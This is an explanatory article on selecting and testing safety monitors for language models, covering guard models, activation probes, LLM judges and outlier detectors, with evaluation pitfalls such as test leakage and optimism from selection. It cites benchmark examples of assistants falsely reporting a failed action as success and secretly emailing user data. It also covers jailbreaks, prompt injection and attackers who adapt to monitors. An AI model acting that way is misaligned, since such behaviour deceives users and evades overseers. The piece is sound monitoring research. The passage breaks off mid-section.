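# Choosing and validating AI safety monitors when no examples of future failures exist

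## What a safety monitor does and why its test set is missing

A safety monitor checks an AI system's inputs, outputs or internal computations while the system runs. It gives each case a score and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. The alarm may block an answer, call in a human reviewer or start a slower, more expensive check. Developers use monitors because people keep finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a safety-trained language model to comply with requests it should refuse. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes work behind the monitors that Google runs on its Gemini models to catch requests for help with cyberattacks.

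Anyone choosing a monitor would like to test the candidates on the failures they will meet. Test sets exist for jailbreaks and other familiar failure modes (kinds of unsafe behaviour, not single instances), but nobody can collect examples of a failure mode that hasn't been seen. Once someone does collect examples and uses them to build, tune or choose a monitor, that failure is no longer unforeseen for that monitor. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) point out that off-the-shelf monitors have already trained on vast safety datasets, so finding several failures that are new to them would take a research project of its own. They add that developers would probably train the next generation of models against whatever the project found. They therefore trained their own monitors on deliberately narrow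 data.

### Four kinds of monitor, one conversation

A conversation from the MOOD benchmark shows how the kinds of monitor differ. A user asks an assistant to create a playlist named "Gym Beats" with three songs. The assistant calls its playlist function, the function returns an error, and the assistant congratulates the user on the new playlist. The failure is the mismatch between the error and the assistant's reply, and no single sentence looks dangerous by itself.

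A guard model is a language model further trained on conversations labelled safe or unsafe. Its score is the probability that a conversation is unsafe. In the MOOD training data, function calls always succeed and are labelled "safe", so a guard model can learn that function calls are harmless and give the playlist conversation a low score. With the threshold set so that 1% of ordinary safe conversations trigger an alarm, a 9-billion-parameter guard model caught 90.8% of unsafe conversations from the same source as its training data, but 0.6% of the conversations in the playlist's family.

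An activation probe is a much smaller classifier. As a language model processes text, it computes a long vector of numbers, the activations, for each token (a word or piece of a word). The simplest probe multiplies each token's vector *x* by a learned weight vector *w* and averages over the *n* tokens: score = (1/*n*) Σ *w*·*x*. Because the monitored model has already computed the activations, the probe needs little extra compute, more than 10,000 times less than a language-model monitor in the Gemini work. Whether the playlist conversation gets a high score depends on whether the activations for a false report lie in the direction of *w*, which was learned from other failures. The probe's accuracy on those other failures doesn't show whether they do.

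A language model used as a judge needs only instructions, not special training. Feng and colleagues had a model rate how well each conversation complied with a written set of principles, from 0 to 100. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, instead gave the judge two possible verdicts and compared the probabilities it assigned to them. The 9-billion-parameter judge in Feng and colleagues' tests caught only 1.3% of cases like the playlist, even though a judge can read both the error message and the false report. It sometimes gave safe conversations low scores too, so keeping false alarms at 1% required a very strict threshold. The model is small by current standards, so this figure is not a reliable estimate for a frontier model.

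An outlier detector scores how different a conversation is from its training data, without judging whether it is harmful. One version uses perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model trained on safe conversations predicts the next token. Another fits a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution, with mean μ and covariance Σ, to the activations of safe conversations. It then computes the Mahalanobis distance of a new activation vector *z* from the mean, √((*z*−μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*z*−μ)), which is ordinary distance rescaled by how much the data vary in each direction. Few tokens in the playlist conversation are surprising, so the average perplexity hardly changes, and adding a perplexity score to the guard model left recall on this family at 0.1%. Adding the Mahalanobis distance raised recall to 2.7%, but the same combination also flagged 98.4% of safe conversations translated into Swahili.

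Developers often chain different kinds of monitor together. The cascade that Kramár and colleagues tested allows requests with low probe scores, flags those with high scores, and sends only the rest to a language model. One such cascade had a lower test loss than the language model alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. Rankings of the individual kinds are less stable. In *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025), activation probes beat much larger language-model judges, but the test set came from a data collection for which nobody had tuned the judges.

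### Scores, thresholds and error rates

The following scores are invented. They come from one imaginary monitor on nine conversations, five safe and four unsafe.

| Conversation | True label | Score | Alarm at 0.50 | Alarm at 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe for bread | safe | 0.05 | no | no |
| Playlist created, correctly reported | safe | 0.10 | no | no |
| Translation of a letter | safe | 0.20 | no | no |
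| Question about a medicine dose | safe | 0.30 | no | no |
| History of a famous poisoning | safe | 0.60 | yes | no |
| Playlist failed, success reported | unsafe | 0.15 | no | no |
| Praise for a reckless plan | unsafe | 0.55 | yes | no |
| Harmful request in code, answered | unsafe | 0.70 | yes | yes |
| Open instructions for a weapon | unsafe | 0.90 | yes | yes |

Recall is the share of unsafe cases that trigger the alarm, and the false positive rate is the share of safe cases that do. At a threshold of 0.50, the monitor has a recall of 3 in 4 and a false positive rate of 1 in 5. Raising the threshold to 0.65 removes the false alarm, but the monitor then misses one more unsafe case and recall falls to 2 in 4. A recall figure therefore means little without the corresponding false positive rate. Evaluators usually fix that rate first. They choose the threshold *t* so that a share α of safe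 conversations score above it, then report the share of unsafe conversations that score above *t*.

AUROC doesn't require choosing a threshold. It is the probability that a random unsafe case scores above a random safe one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The table has 4 × 5 = 20 pairs of one unsafe and one safe conversation, and the unsafe one scores higher in 16 of them, so the AUROC is 0.80. Because AUROC averages over every possible threshold, it can look excellent even when the monitor does poorly at the few thresholds that are practical to use. The probe design that McKenzie and colleagues chose had a mean AUROC above 0.95 on their development data. On the test data, with false positives held at 1%, their best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes conversations and the best language-model monitor caught 55%.

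### How new a failure can be

Suppose a monitor's builders have labelled a thousand conversations in which an assistant falsely reports that a function call succeeded. Another such report, about a calendar entry, is a new instance of a known failure. If an assistant calls a function it does not have and makes up the result, that is a new variant, because the deception is related but the cues in the text are different. If an assistant quietly emails the user's data to a stranger while answering a question about prime numbers (another MOOD example), that is a new failure mode, provided nothing like it was used in building the monitor.

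Whether a failure is a variant of a known mode or a new mode is a matter of judgement. MOOD treats the false reports and the hidden calls as separate failure modes, yet training the 9-billion-parameter guard model on the hidden calls raised its recall on the playlist family from 0.6% to 28.4%. Training it on any of the other five added failures left that recall below 3%. *BELLS* (Dorn, Variengien and colleagues, 2024), a proposed set of benchmarks for monitors, similarly distinguishes a new kind of jailbreak from something of an entirely different nature. It proposes "emerging failure tests" for both, and separate "established failure tests" for well-defined problems.

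An ordinary random train-test split shuffles all labelled conversations and sets some aside, so every failure mode, and nearly every common variant, lands on both sides. It therefore measures performance only on new instances of failure modes already in the training data, and the result is usually flattering. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, give the general rule that whatever will be new when the system is in use must also be new in the test. In their example, 600 segments of brain recording from 30 patients count as only 30 independent observations if the question is how a classifier will do on the next patient. By the same count, the seven unsafe test sets outside MOOD's training distribution hold 10,235 conversations but only seven failure modes, so the sample size for estimating how a monitor will do on the next failure mode is seven.

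### Two problems that stand in for this one

Researchers in other parts of machine learning have worked for years on classifiers that must handle something absent from their training data. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) describes domain generalization, in which the learner receives labelled datasets from several domains and must do well on a new domain from which it has no data, labelled or unlabelled. (If it had unlabelled data from the new domain, the problem would be the easier one of domain adaptation.) The domains might be hospitals, each with its own scanners and patients. In one standard test, they are handwritten digits rotated by 0, 15, 30, 45, 60 or 75 degrees, and the researcher trains the classifier on five of the angles and tests it on the sixth. Success depends on the assumption that some relation between input and label holds in every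 domain, including the unseen one.

Open-set recognition starts from missing classes. Scheirer, de Rezende Rocha and colleagues (2013), in *Toward Open Set Recognition*, observed that almost all tests of computer vision had been "closed set", with every class in the test known at training time, and argued that real applications are open. An open-set classifier has to sort the familiar classes correctly and reject inputs from classes it has never met. The field distinguishes what the classifier may encounter as follows, in the wording of Geng, Huang and Chen (2018), in *Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition*, a survey:

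- Known classes come with labelled training examples.
- Known unknowns are labelled examples of things the classifier should not accept, such as background images.
- Unknown unknowns are classes about which there was no information in training.

In face recognition, for example, *Toward Open Set Face* (2017) defines known unknowns as people who are on file but not of interest, and unknown unknowns as people the system has never encountered.

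Flagging low-confidence inputs does not solve this. *Learning and the Unknown* distinguishes uncertain inputs from unknown ones, since an unknown input need not look uncertain to the classifier. The guard model's 0.6% on false reports is consistent with this, as the conversations were new and their scores stayed below the alarm threshold.

Domain generalization and open-set recognition each capture part of the monitor's problem. In domain generalization, known failure modes can be treated as the training domains and an unforeseen one as domain *d*+1. But a label there keeps its meaning across domains, since a rotated 7 is still a 7, whereas "unsafe" may depend on quite different features in a weapons recipe and in a lie about a playlist. Open-set recognition allows for entirely new classes, but it treats rejecting anything unfamiliar as correct, which is right for a monitor only when the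 unfamiliar thing is also harmful. The Swahili conversations were unknown unknowns that a good monitor should have let pass. Geng and colleagues also measure how open a task is with 1 − √(2*T*/(*T*+*E*)), where *T* is the number of classes in training and *E* the number in testing. Nobody can compute this for a deployed monitor, because *E* would have to include failures that haven't happened yet.

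The analogy weakens further once a monitor is in use, partly because failures may be very rare. McKenzie and colleagues balanced their test sets to half high-stakes and half low-stakes, which is sensible for comparing methods, but a service with a million conversations a day might have only a hundred unsafe ones. At a false positive rate of 1%, it would get about 10,000 false alarms a day, and even with perfect recall only about one alarm in a hundred would be real. Some failures also come from attackers who, unlike a new hospital, search for inputs the monitor gets wrong, so average performance on past domains is a poor guide to performance against them. Kramár and colleagues report that their techniques did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the monitor.

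Labels are the other weak point. Dorn and colleagues note that nobody can fully define in advance what counts as an anomaly in monitoring, because new failure modes turn up after release. Even a concept as plain as "high stakes" has unclear cases. McKenzie and colleagues had a language model rate every example from 1 to 10 and threw out those rated 4 to 7. Their scores therefore describe only performance on clear cases, though an unforeseen failure may well be unclear at first.

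### Choosing a monitor and measuring it

A developer usually has several candidate monitors to test, because each choice of model layer, prompt, architecture and random starting point produces a different one. Selection means picking one of them, and estimation means predicting how well it will perform. Using the same data for both requires a correction, even when the data are perfectly representative.

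Candidate *i* has a true recall *r*ᵢ and a measured recall *r̂*ᵢ on a finite test set, which equals *r*ᵢ plus an error that averages to zero. This makes *r̂*ᵢ an unbiased estimate for a monitor chosen before testing. But choosing the candidate with the largest *r̂*ᵢ favours those that were lucky on this test set, so the winning score tends to be too high: E[max *r̂*ᵢ] ≥ max *r*ᵢ. If ten monitors each have a true recall of 50% and each is tested on its own 100 unsafe conversations, the typical error is 5 percentage points, and the best of the ten will show a recall of about 58% on average. The extra 8 points are due to chance, so the winner would average 50% on new test sets.

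Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, measured the effect on simulated datasets of 40 samples with 6,000 random features. The two classes did not differ, so no classifier could have a true error rate below 50%. They tuned each classifier by cross-validation, which trains on part of the data, tests on the rest and rotates the parts, and recorded the error of the best setting. That error was below 30% in 18.5% of the datasets for one type of classifier and in 38% for another, although both performed at chance on fresh data.

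According to *Bootstrapping the Out-of-sample Predictions for Efficient and Accurate Cross-Validation* (2017), the size of the bias depends on the number of candidates, how correlated their results are, the sample size, and how much better the best candidate truly is than the others. The simplest remedy is a second dataset kept unused until the choice is final. When data are scarce, nested cross-validation repeats the whole selection in an inner loop and scores each winner on outer data not used to choose it. This nearly removed the bias in Varma and Simon's experiments, but *BRIDGE* (2026) notes that the resulting score describes the selection procedure, not the particular model deployed.

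These remedies remove only the optimism that comes from choosing. The corrected estimate still depends on the kind of data in the outer part. If that part holds new instances of familiar failures, the estimate is valid only for new instances of those failures. Estimating performance on new failure modes requires holding out whole modes, and few are available. The guard model's recall on the seven MOOD failures ran from 0.0% on insecure code to 82.7% on responses that try to control the user. Holding out three of the seven for estimation could have given an average recall anywhere from 1% to 60%, depending on which three.

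## How knowledge of the test failures leaks into a monitor

Leaving a failure mode out of the training data doesn't make it unforeseen. Suppose a developer trains activation probes on weapons recipes and reckless flattery, and keeps the playlist conversations, with their false reports of success, for the final test. No probe trains on a false report. The playlist conversations can still shape the monitor in at least five ways:

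- The developer trains a probe on each of 20 layers and keeps the one that catches the most playlist conversations.
- The developer tracks recall on the playlist conversations during training and stops when it peaks.
- After a disappointing test, the developer drops the early layers from the search and then runs a new search by the book.
- The developer copies an architecture that came top of a public leaderboard whose test set includes false reports.
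- The language model under the probe learned from many similar conversations in pretraining, its initial training on a huge body of text.

All of these are leakage, and they can happen without bad faith. For example, the developer may not know what the pretraining data contained. In every case, the monitor's recall was measured on a failure that a person or an earlier dataset had already partly revealed.

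### Tuning on the test domain

Researchers in domain generalization met this problem early because their field has no natural validation set. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz reviewed the literature in 2020 and found that some papers chose hyperparameters by unstudied heuristics, while others did not explain their choices. Some of the reported gains could therefore have come from tuning on the test data. In response, they built DomainBed, a common test suite of seven image datasets with three to six domains each. For every dataset, they hid one domain, trained on the others, and tried 20 random hyperparameter configurations per algorithm. They then compared three rules for choosing among the 20 configurations. They repeated the study three times with new random choices, training 45,900 networks in total.

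In training-domain validation, researchers set aside a fifth of the data from each training domain, pool it, and pick the model with the highest accuracy on this held-out data. The method relies on the test domain being similar to the training domains. Choosing a monitor this way means comparing candidates on new examples of known failures.

In leave-one-domain-out validation, the researcher trains several models for each configuration, leaving a different training domain out of each, and tests each model on the domain left out. The researcher then chooses the configuration with the best average score and retrains it on all the training domains. This rule assumes that the training and test domains come from the same larger population of domains, and that the goal is good average performance over that population.

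Oracle selection picks the model with the highest accuracy on a sample of the test domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz included it for algorithms whose inventors had proposed no selection rule, and they state that it is not a valid way to benchmark. They allowed 20 queries per algorithm, one for each configuration, and only at the end of training. Without a limit, a researcher could train on the test domain. In the published version, they report also trying to limit the number of test examples, but the results varied too much. An oracle score can be too high because the choice uses test data, or too low because the query limit rules out a wider search.

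"In Search of Lost Domain Generalization" makes two recommendations. Whoever proposes an algorithm should also specify how to select its hyperparameters, since an algorithm without a selection rule is incomplete. Researchers who use oracle selection, which chooses hyperparameters using data from the test domain, should clearly label the results and state how they limited access to that domain. Under the first recommendation, a probe on the residual activations becomes a candidate monitor only when it comes with a rule for choosing the layer, such as picking the one with the best recall on known failures. Another team could apply that rule without seeing the test failures.

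Most of the field's apparent progress disappeared once every algorithm was tuned in the same way. The published study compares 13 specialized algorithms with plain training, which minimizes the average error on the pooled data. Under training-domain validation, the best of the 13 beat plain training by an average of 0.9 points. Under leave-one-domain-out validation, the same algorithm led by 1.8 points, although the paper's text gives one point as the largest lead under any validation rule. Plain training also benefited from a larger network than some earlier papers had used, so leakage may not explain all of the gains reported earlier.

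### A dataset on which the selection rule picks the winner

Colored MNIST shows most clearly how the choice of rule can affect results. The classifier sees a coloured handwritten digit and must predict one of two labels. The digit's shape predicts the label correctly 75% of the time in every domain. Its colour does so 90% of the time in one domain, 80% in another and 10% in the third. A classifier that relies on colour therefore does well in the first two domains and far worse than chance in the third.

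Invariant risk minimization is one of the specialized algorithms that target this kind of problem. It looks for an internal representation on which the same final classifier is optimal in every training domain. Shape should meet that requirement, but colour should not, because its reliability changes between domains. The table gives average accuracy, in percent, over the three choices of hidden domain. The figures come from the first version of the DomainBed study and from the published version, for which the researchers reran the experiments.

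| Selection rule | Plain training, first version | Invariant risk minimization, first version | Plain training, published | Invariant risk minimization, published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | 52.0 | 51.8 | 51.5 | 52.0 |
| Leave-one-domain-out | 34.2 | 36.3 | 36.7 | 40.3 |
| Oracle selection | 58.5 | 70.2 | 57.8 | 67.7 |

Under training-domain validation, invariant risk minimization and plain training differ by only about half a point, and which one leads differs between versions. Under oracle selection, invariant risk minimization leads by 11.7 points in the first version and 9.9 in the published one. The gap under leave-one-domain-out is no larger than the noise, since the published score of 40.3 has a standard error of 4.2. On the average of all seven datasets, oracle selection put invariant risk minimization ahead of plain training in the first version, 69.2 to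 68.9, but behind it after the rerun for the published version, 66.9 to 68.7.

Nearly all of the oracle's effect comes from the domain in which colour misleads. With that domain hidden, the first version reports 10.1% for invariant risk minimization under training-domain validation and 65.2% under oracle selection. Both rules selected from the same 20 trained models, so the search had produced a model that mostly ignored colour. Training-domain validation did not select it because, on validation images from the 90% and 80% domains, a classifier that uses only shape scores 75%, while one that uses colour scores 85%.

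Gagnon-Audet, Ahuja and colleagues (2022) found the same pattern on three artificial datasets with a similar design in *WOODS*, a benchmark for time-series data. All nine methods scored about 10% with training-domain validation. With selection on the test domain, invariant risk minimization averaged 54.1% and plain training 23.7%. Even 54.1% is only a little better than guessing, so knowledge of the test domain helped the method avoid a misleading cue but did not make it accurate.

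Misleading cues of this kind can also affect monitors. In MOOD, for example, function calls are always safe in the training data but not in the playlist family. A developer who tunes on playlist conversations will learn that the cue reverses, which they wouldn't know when facing an unforeseen failure.

The DomainBed results are weaker evidence against leave-one-domain-out, and so against holding out whole failure modes when choosing a monitor, than their overall averages suggest. With plain training, the average over all seven datasets was 67.0 under training-domain validation and 63.8 under leave-one-domain-out, but Colored MNIST alone accounts for about 2.5 of those 3.2 points. On the other six datasets, training-domain validation leads by an average of 0.8 points. In the published version, the overall averages are 66.6 and 63.2, and the average lead on the other six datasets is 1.5 points.

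Colored MNIST has too few domains for leave-one-domain-out to work. One of the three is hidden for the test and another is left out for validation, so each inner model trains on a single domain, which can't show that colour is unreliable. If the 90% domain is hidden, an inner model trained on the 80% domain learns to follow colour and scores 10% on the 10% domain. One trained on the 10% domain learns to predict the opposite of what colour suggests and scores 20% on the 80% domain. A configuration that learns well therefore averages 15%, while one that learns almost nothing scores nearer 50% and is selected. This probably explains why, in the first version, plain training with the 90% or the 80% domain hidden reached about 73% under training-domain validation but only about 46% under leave-one-domain-out.

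A developer with three known failure modes is in much the same position. After setting one aside for the final test and another for selection, the developer has only one left to train on, and a monitor trained on one mode cannot learn which cues the modes share.

### How much of a winning score is luck

The inflation that comes from picking a winner grows with the number of candidates. Suppose a developer tests 20 monitors with the same true recall, and each measured recall has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. That is roughly the error from testing on 280 unsafe conversations when recall is near 50%. The largest of 20 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.87, so the winning monitor's score will on average be 1.87 × 3 ≈ 5.6 points too high. With *k* candidates and error σ, the general formula is

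expected excess = σ · *m*ₖ,

where *m*ₖ is the average largest value of *k* standard normal draws. It grows slowly: the excess is 3.5 points for 5 candidates, 5.6 for 20 and 7.5 for 100.

In practice the errors are rarely independent, because the developer tests every candidate on the same conversations, and an unusually easy set raises all the scores together. If each pair of errors has correlation ρ, the excess from choosing shrinks by a factor of √(1−ρ), so a correlation of 0.75 halves it to 2.8 points. If the errors are independent but true recalls also vary, with a standard deviation of 3 points, the winner of 20 will score about 8 points above the average candidate, but its true recall will be only about 4 points higher.

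Tuning the monitor on half of the playlist conversations and testing it on the other half would remove this luck, but not the leakage. DomainBed's oracle chooses a model using a fifth of the images in the test domain and measures final accuracy on the rest, so a lucky fit to particular images cannot explain the rise from 10.1% to 65.2%. The images used for selection carried information about the whole domain, namely that colour was misleading there.

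Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, tried to quantify the leak. They used two datasets with six domains each. NICO++ has photographs of the same kinds of object in different settings, such as grass, water or dim light, and DomainNet has pictures of the same things in different styles. For each dataset, they trained on three domains and tested on the other three, then swapped the groups. They measured leakage as test accuracy after oracle selection minus test accuracy after selection on held-back training data.

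Yu and colleagues also varied how many test domains a single choice of hyperparameters had to serve. On the grass, outdoor and water domains of NICO++, the leakage was 1.26 points when the oracle could choose separately for each domain, 0.84 when one choice had to serve two domains and 0.72 when it had to serve all three. On the other three NICO++ domains, the leakage fell from 0.49 to 0.10. A configuration that happens to suit one domain seldom suits several, so they recommend testing every trained model on more than one domain. Developers of monitors should likewise report results for one monitor, with one set of hyperparameters, across all the held-out failure modes.

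The size of the leak depends heavily on the data. With one test domain, it was 0.82 points on one half of DomainNet and 0.07 on the other. Both are small next to the 55-point jump on Colored MNIST, but they matter because the best specialized algorithm beat plain training by only 0.9 points. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz instead treat this kind of gap, about 2 points for plain training, as room for improvement, since a better selection rule might capture some of it without seeing the test domain. Whether the gap counts as leakage depends on which score a researcher reports.

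Some researchers still report the oracle score. *Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) presents a new algorithm and uses oracle selection throughout its main DomainBed comparison. The paper names the rule and limits every method to 20 configurations, broadly in line with DomainBed's guidelines. In that comparison the new algorithm averages 71.7 and plain training 68.7. Further experiments, which fix one of the algorithm's settings at a time, give its results under both rules. Its highest average under training-domain validation is 66.9, and the same version scores 70.5 under oracle selection. Plain training scored 66.6 under training-domain validation in the published DomainBed study. The two sets of experiments don't match exactly, but on these figures a lead of 3 points shrinks to about 0.3. One paper can't show how common the practice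 is, but a reader who looks only at this one's main table could easily take an oracle result for a forecast.

### Outlier detectors tuned on the outliers they must catch

Knowledge of the test failures can leak into an outlier detector through its settings. The detector needs only ordinary data to learn what is normal, but most detectors also have a threshold and a few other settings that someone has to choose. *Hyperparameter-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Softmax of Scaled Cosine Similarity* (Techapanurak, Suganuma and Okatani, 2019) reports that most studies at the time tested on one pair of datasets, one normal and one of outliers, and that many chose the settings using some of the same outliers that the detector then had to catch.

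Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2019), in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, argue that such a test measures the wrong ability. With examples of the outliers in hand, the task becomes ordinary classification, and the detector can succeed by learning what distinguishes two particular datasets. In use, the outliers will come from somewhere else. They proposed a test with three datasets:

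1. Train the underlying model on normal data, such as a collection of small photographs.
2. Choose the threshold and other settings using further normal data and one dataset of outliers, such as handwritten digits.
3. Measure accuracy on fresh normal data and a different dataset of outliers, such as pictures of clothing.

They then repeat this for every compatible combination of datasets and average the results. Normal and outlying images count equally, so guessing gives 50%.

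The comparison included a binary classifier trained directly to separate normal images from the outliers in the second step. It was almost perfect when tested on those two datasets, but its average accuracy fell to 68% on a third. Two-dataset tests tended to inflate scores most for detectors with more freedom to fit the tuning outliers, so these tests can also rank the candidates wrongly. The best method was ODIN, which makes a small change to each image, rescales the classifier's outputs and flags the image if the highest class probability is still low. Its average accuracy stayed below 80% on the larger, more varied images.

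Shafaei and colleagues compute the error bars on these averages from 308 combinations per method. The combinations reuse seven image datasets and two kinds of random noise, so they are far from 308 independent trials. The error bars are probably too narrow for predicting how a detector will do on a new kind of outlier. The fall from near-perfect to 68% would still be clear with wider error bars.

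Techapanurak and colleagues reran a version of this test with more outlier datasets and varied the outliers used for tuning. A detector based on the Mahalanobis distance was among the best on two-dataset tests, but here its average AUROC was unstable and depended on the dataset used to tune it. No tuning set was best for every kind of outlier. Other photographs or random noise worked best for catching one set of shrunken photographs, while handwritten digits and letters worked best for catching pictures of clothing. To pick the right tuning set, a developer would have to know roughly what the outliers will look like, which a developer with no examples of future failures doesn't know. Tuning without any outliers avoids this particular leak.

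### Stopping, searching and copying

The remaining routes are harder to spot because a developer can follow a sound selection rule exactly and still let in information about the test failures before or during the search.

Using test scores to decide when to stop training multiplies the number of candidates. If a developer trains 20 configurations and checks each one against the test failures at 50 points during training, they choose from 1,000 monitors instead of 20. With independent errors of 3 points, the amount by which the winner's score overstates its performance would rise from 5.6 to about 9.7 points. The real increase would be smaller because versions of a monitor saved close together behave alike. The developer also learns something specific to the failure, such as that recall on false reports peaks early and then drops as the monitor comes to rely on cues from the training failures.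 DomainBed's oracle rule bars early stopping for this reason. As a compromise, one of Gagnon-Audet and colleagues' rules uses the training domains to decide when to stop each run and the test domain only to choose between runs, which is still oracle selection.

The search range can carry information from earlier tests. DomainBed draws its 20 configurations at random from ranges fixed in advance, but Yu and colleagues point out that a researcher could narrow those ranges after seeing test results and then run the standard protocol, and the later steps would show no sign of the leak. Yu and colleagues changed a range themselves without leaking test information. They lowered the range for one algorithm's penalty weight by a factor of ten because its training loss would not fall at the old values, and training loss contains no information about the test domain. If they had made the same change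 because test accuracy was poor, it would have been a leak. A reader could distinguish the two cases only from a record of the reasons for the change.

Researchers also reuse hyperparameter search ranges from earlier papers. For ODIN, Shafaei and colleagues searched the range its inventors had suggested. Techapanurak and colleagues describe how the inventors had set ODIN's two hyperparameters using samples of the same outliers they tested it on. Some knowledge of those outliers may therefore have leaked into Shafaei and colleagues' test, even though it was designed to exclude such knowledge. The effect is probably small, since a broad range reveals much less about the outliers than a single tuned value.

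Choosing an architecture because it scored best on a public benchmark means selecting on that benchmark's test set, with the search spread over many research groups. Nobody counts the architectures they tried, so nobody can work out how much of the winner's lead is luck. Removing settings from a method doesn't necessarily prevent this leak. The detector that Techapanurak and colleagues propose has no hyperparameters for outlier detection, and it did well in the three-dataset test. But they also compared several designs of its final layers by how well each detected shrunken photographs from TinyImageNet, which is also one of the outlier datasets in their main tests. With CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, as the normal data, AUROC was 97.7% for the design they adopted and 89.9% for one with an extra layer. If comparisons like this one guided the design, the architecture itself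 contains information about the test outliers.

Leaderboard positions may not carry over to a new test. Yu and colleagues reranked ten algorithms after changing the pretraining and, on the two largest datasets, testing each model on two domains at once. Fishr, an algorithm developed under the DomainBed protocol, fell from third place to eighth on one new leaderboard and sixth on the other. RSC rose from seventh to second on both, and SWAD stayed first on both. Some of this movement is noise, because many of the averages lie within a point of each other. Still, a developer who copied the third-placed method would have had little reason to expect it to stay third.

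A public benchmark becomes less useful for testing whether monitors catch unforeseen failures once people use it to choose designs. If a probe architecture became popular because it caught false reports on MOOD, the playlist conversations have already influenced a developer's choice to adopt it, even if that developer never opens the dataset.

### Pretraining on data that resembles the test

Most of the image classifiers in DomainBed started with weights from a network already trained to label the photographs in ImageNet, a very large collection of everyday images. Several of the supposedly unseen test domains also consist of everyday photographs. Yu and colleagues suspected that much of the accuracy on those domains came from pretraining on ImageNet rather than from what the algorithms had learned from the training domains.

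To check, they compared two ways of adapting the pretrained network. Linear probing trains only the last layer and leaves the pretrained features unchanged. Fine-tuning updates the whole network, so it draws more on the training domains. If the training domains were the main source of success, fine-tuning should do better. On OfficeHome, a dataset of household and office objects in four styles, linear probing scored 67.9% and fine-tuning 65.5%. On PACS, which has photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, the result depended on which domain was hidden. Linear probing was slightly ahead on photographs, 97.7% to 97.4%, but far behind on sketches, 45.9% to 77.1%. In most cases, the more statistically similar a test domain was to ImageNet, the better linear probing did relative to fine-tuning.

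This is good evidence that the pretrained features mattered a great deal, but weaker evidence that ImageNet leaked the test domains. Yu and colleagues note that fine-tuning can also score lower than linear probing because it damages features that were already good. They recommend self-supervised pretraining, which uses the images without their labels. With one such network, MoCo-v2, fine-tuning scored 57.3% on OfficeHome and linear probing scored 43.4%, which they take as a sign of less leakage. But some self-supervised features are hard for a single layer to use. With another network, SimCLR-v2, linear probing scored only 7.5%, compared with 53.8% for fine-tuning. A low score for linear probing may therefore reflect the form of the features as much as a lack of information about the test domain.

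Yu and colleagues also compared the ten algorithms' ranking when trained from scratch with their rankings when using pretrained weights. The correlation was 0.26 for ordinary ImageNet weights and about 0.6 for the two self-supervised networks. This fits their account, though correlations based on ten algorithms are imprecise.

Larger training sets make this leakage harder to rule out. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) notes that researchers once built test sets to differ in style from everything in ImageNet, but datasets collected from the whole web cover so many styles that they may well contain the test domain. It concludes that web-scale training creates only an illusion of generalization to new domains.

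Guard models, activation probes and language-model judges are all built on language models trained on web-scale text, which may include published jailbreaks, research papers describing deceptive assistants, and the benchmarks themselves. Training a guard model on deliberately narrow data, as Feng and colleagues did, controls what the monitor learns in its last stage of training but does not change what the underlying model learned earlier. An activation probe may have a tiny training set, but the directions it can find in the activations depend on all the text the monitored model was trained on.

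Whether this counts as leakage depends on what the developer is using the test for. A developer who only wants the best monitor should use the strongest pretrained model available, and Yu and colleagues say much the same about image classifiers. If that model's pretraining data covered assistants that misreport errors, the monitor will also be better at catching them in use. But recall on false reports may overstate recall on a failure mode that nobody has yet written about, because pretraining helped with the false reports and may not help nearly as much with the new mode. The developer can keep the test failures out of the tuning, the stopping rule and the search range, but usually cannot remove them from a pretrained model. One partial check is to test on failures first described after the model's training data ends.

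## Splitting the known failures: by example, dataset or failure mode

A developer who wants to reserve some known failures for testing has to decide which ones. Suppose the developer has four collections of malicious prompts. AdvBench and HarmBench contain direct requests for harmful help, and WildJailbreak and a multilingual set contain jailbreaks. The developer could set aside a random fifth of all the prompts, all of HarmBench, or both collections of direct requests. All three tests use only prompts the monitor has not seen, but they measure different kinds of generalization.

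| Unit set aside | What training and test data still share | What the score describes |
|---|---|---|
| Random examples | Sources, phrasing, format and kinds of attack | New prompts from the same collections |
| Whole datasets | Kinds of attack, and often format | A new collection of mostly familiar attacks |
| Whole attack categories or failure modes | Whatever all the datasets have in common, such as chat format or the safe data | A kind of failure absent from training |

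A split by date, which sets aside everything that appeared after a cut-off, can resemble any of these rows.

A split tests a monitor only on the differences between the training and test sets. *Rift* (2026) trained a probe on a language model's lies about one subject, such as geography, and tested it on the model's lies about another, such as science or history. All six combinations of training and test subject gave an AUROC of 1.000. But the lies in every subject came from the same template, and *Rift* acknowledges that the probe may have learned the template. A stricter test would train on one format of deception and test on another.

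Near-copies of an example can undermine any of these splits if some are in training and others in test. *Escalate or Close* (2026), a study of monitors for attacks on websites, splits the attacks in one of its datasets by payload (the malicious string), so that no payload appears in both.

### Recognising the dataset instead of the attack

Datasets are often easy to tell apart. Every attack in Mosscap, a collection of attempts to extract a password, follows the same system prompt about guarding a secret word, while the prompts from the Enron collection are all office emails. Since all of Mosscap is malicious and all of Enron is safe, any cue that identifies the source also predicts the label. A monitor that relies on such a cue scores as well on a random split as one that recognizes attacks.

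Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured how much the choice of split matters for activation probes. The benchmark combines 18 public datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The malicious prompts include direct harmful requests, jailbreaks, attempts to extract secrets, and indirect prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in the emails, code or tool outputs that an AI agent reads. Fomin merged one very small dataset into another, Mosscap, which left 17 for the main test. Six contain only malicious prompts, five contain only safe ones and six contain both.

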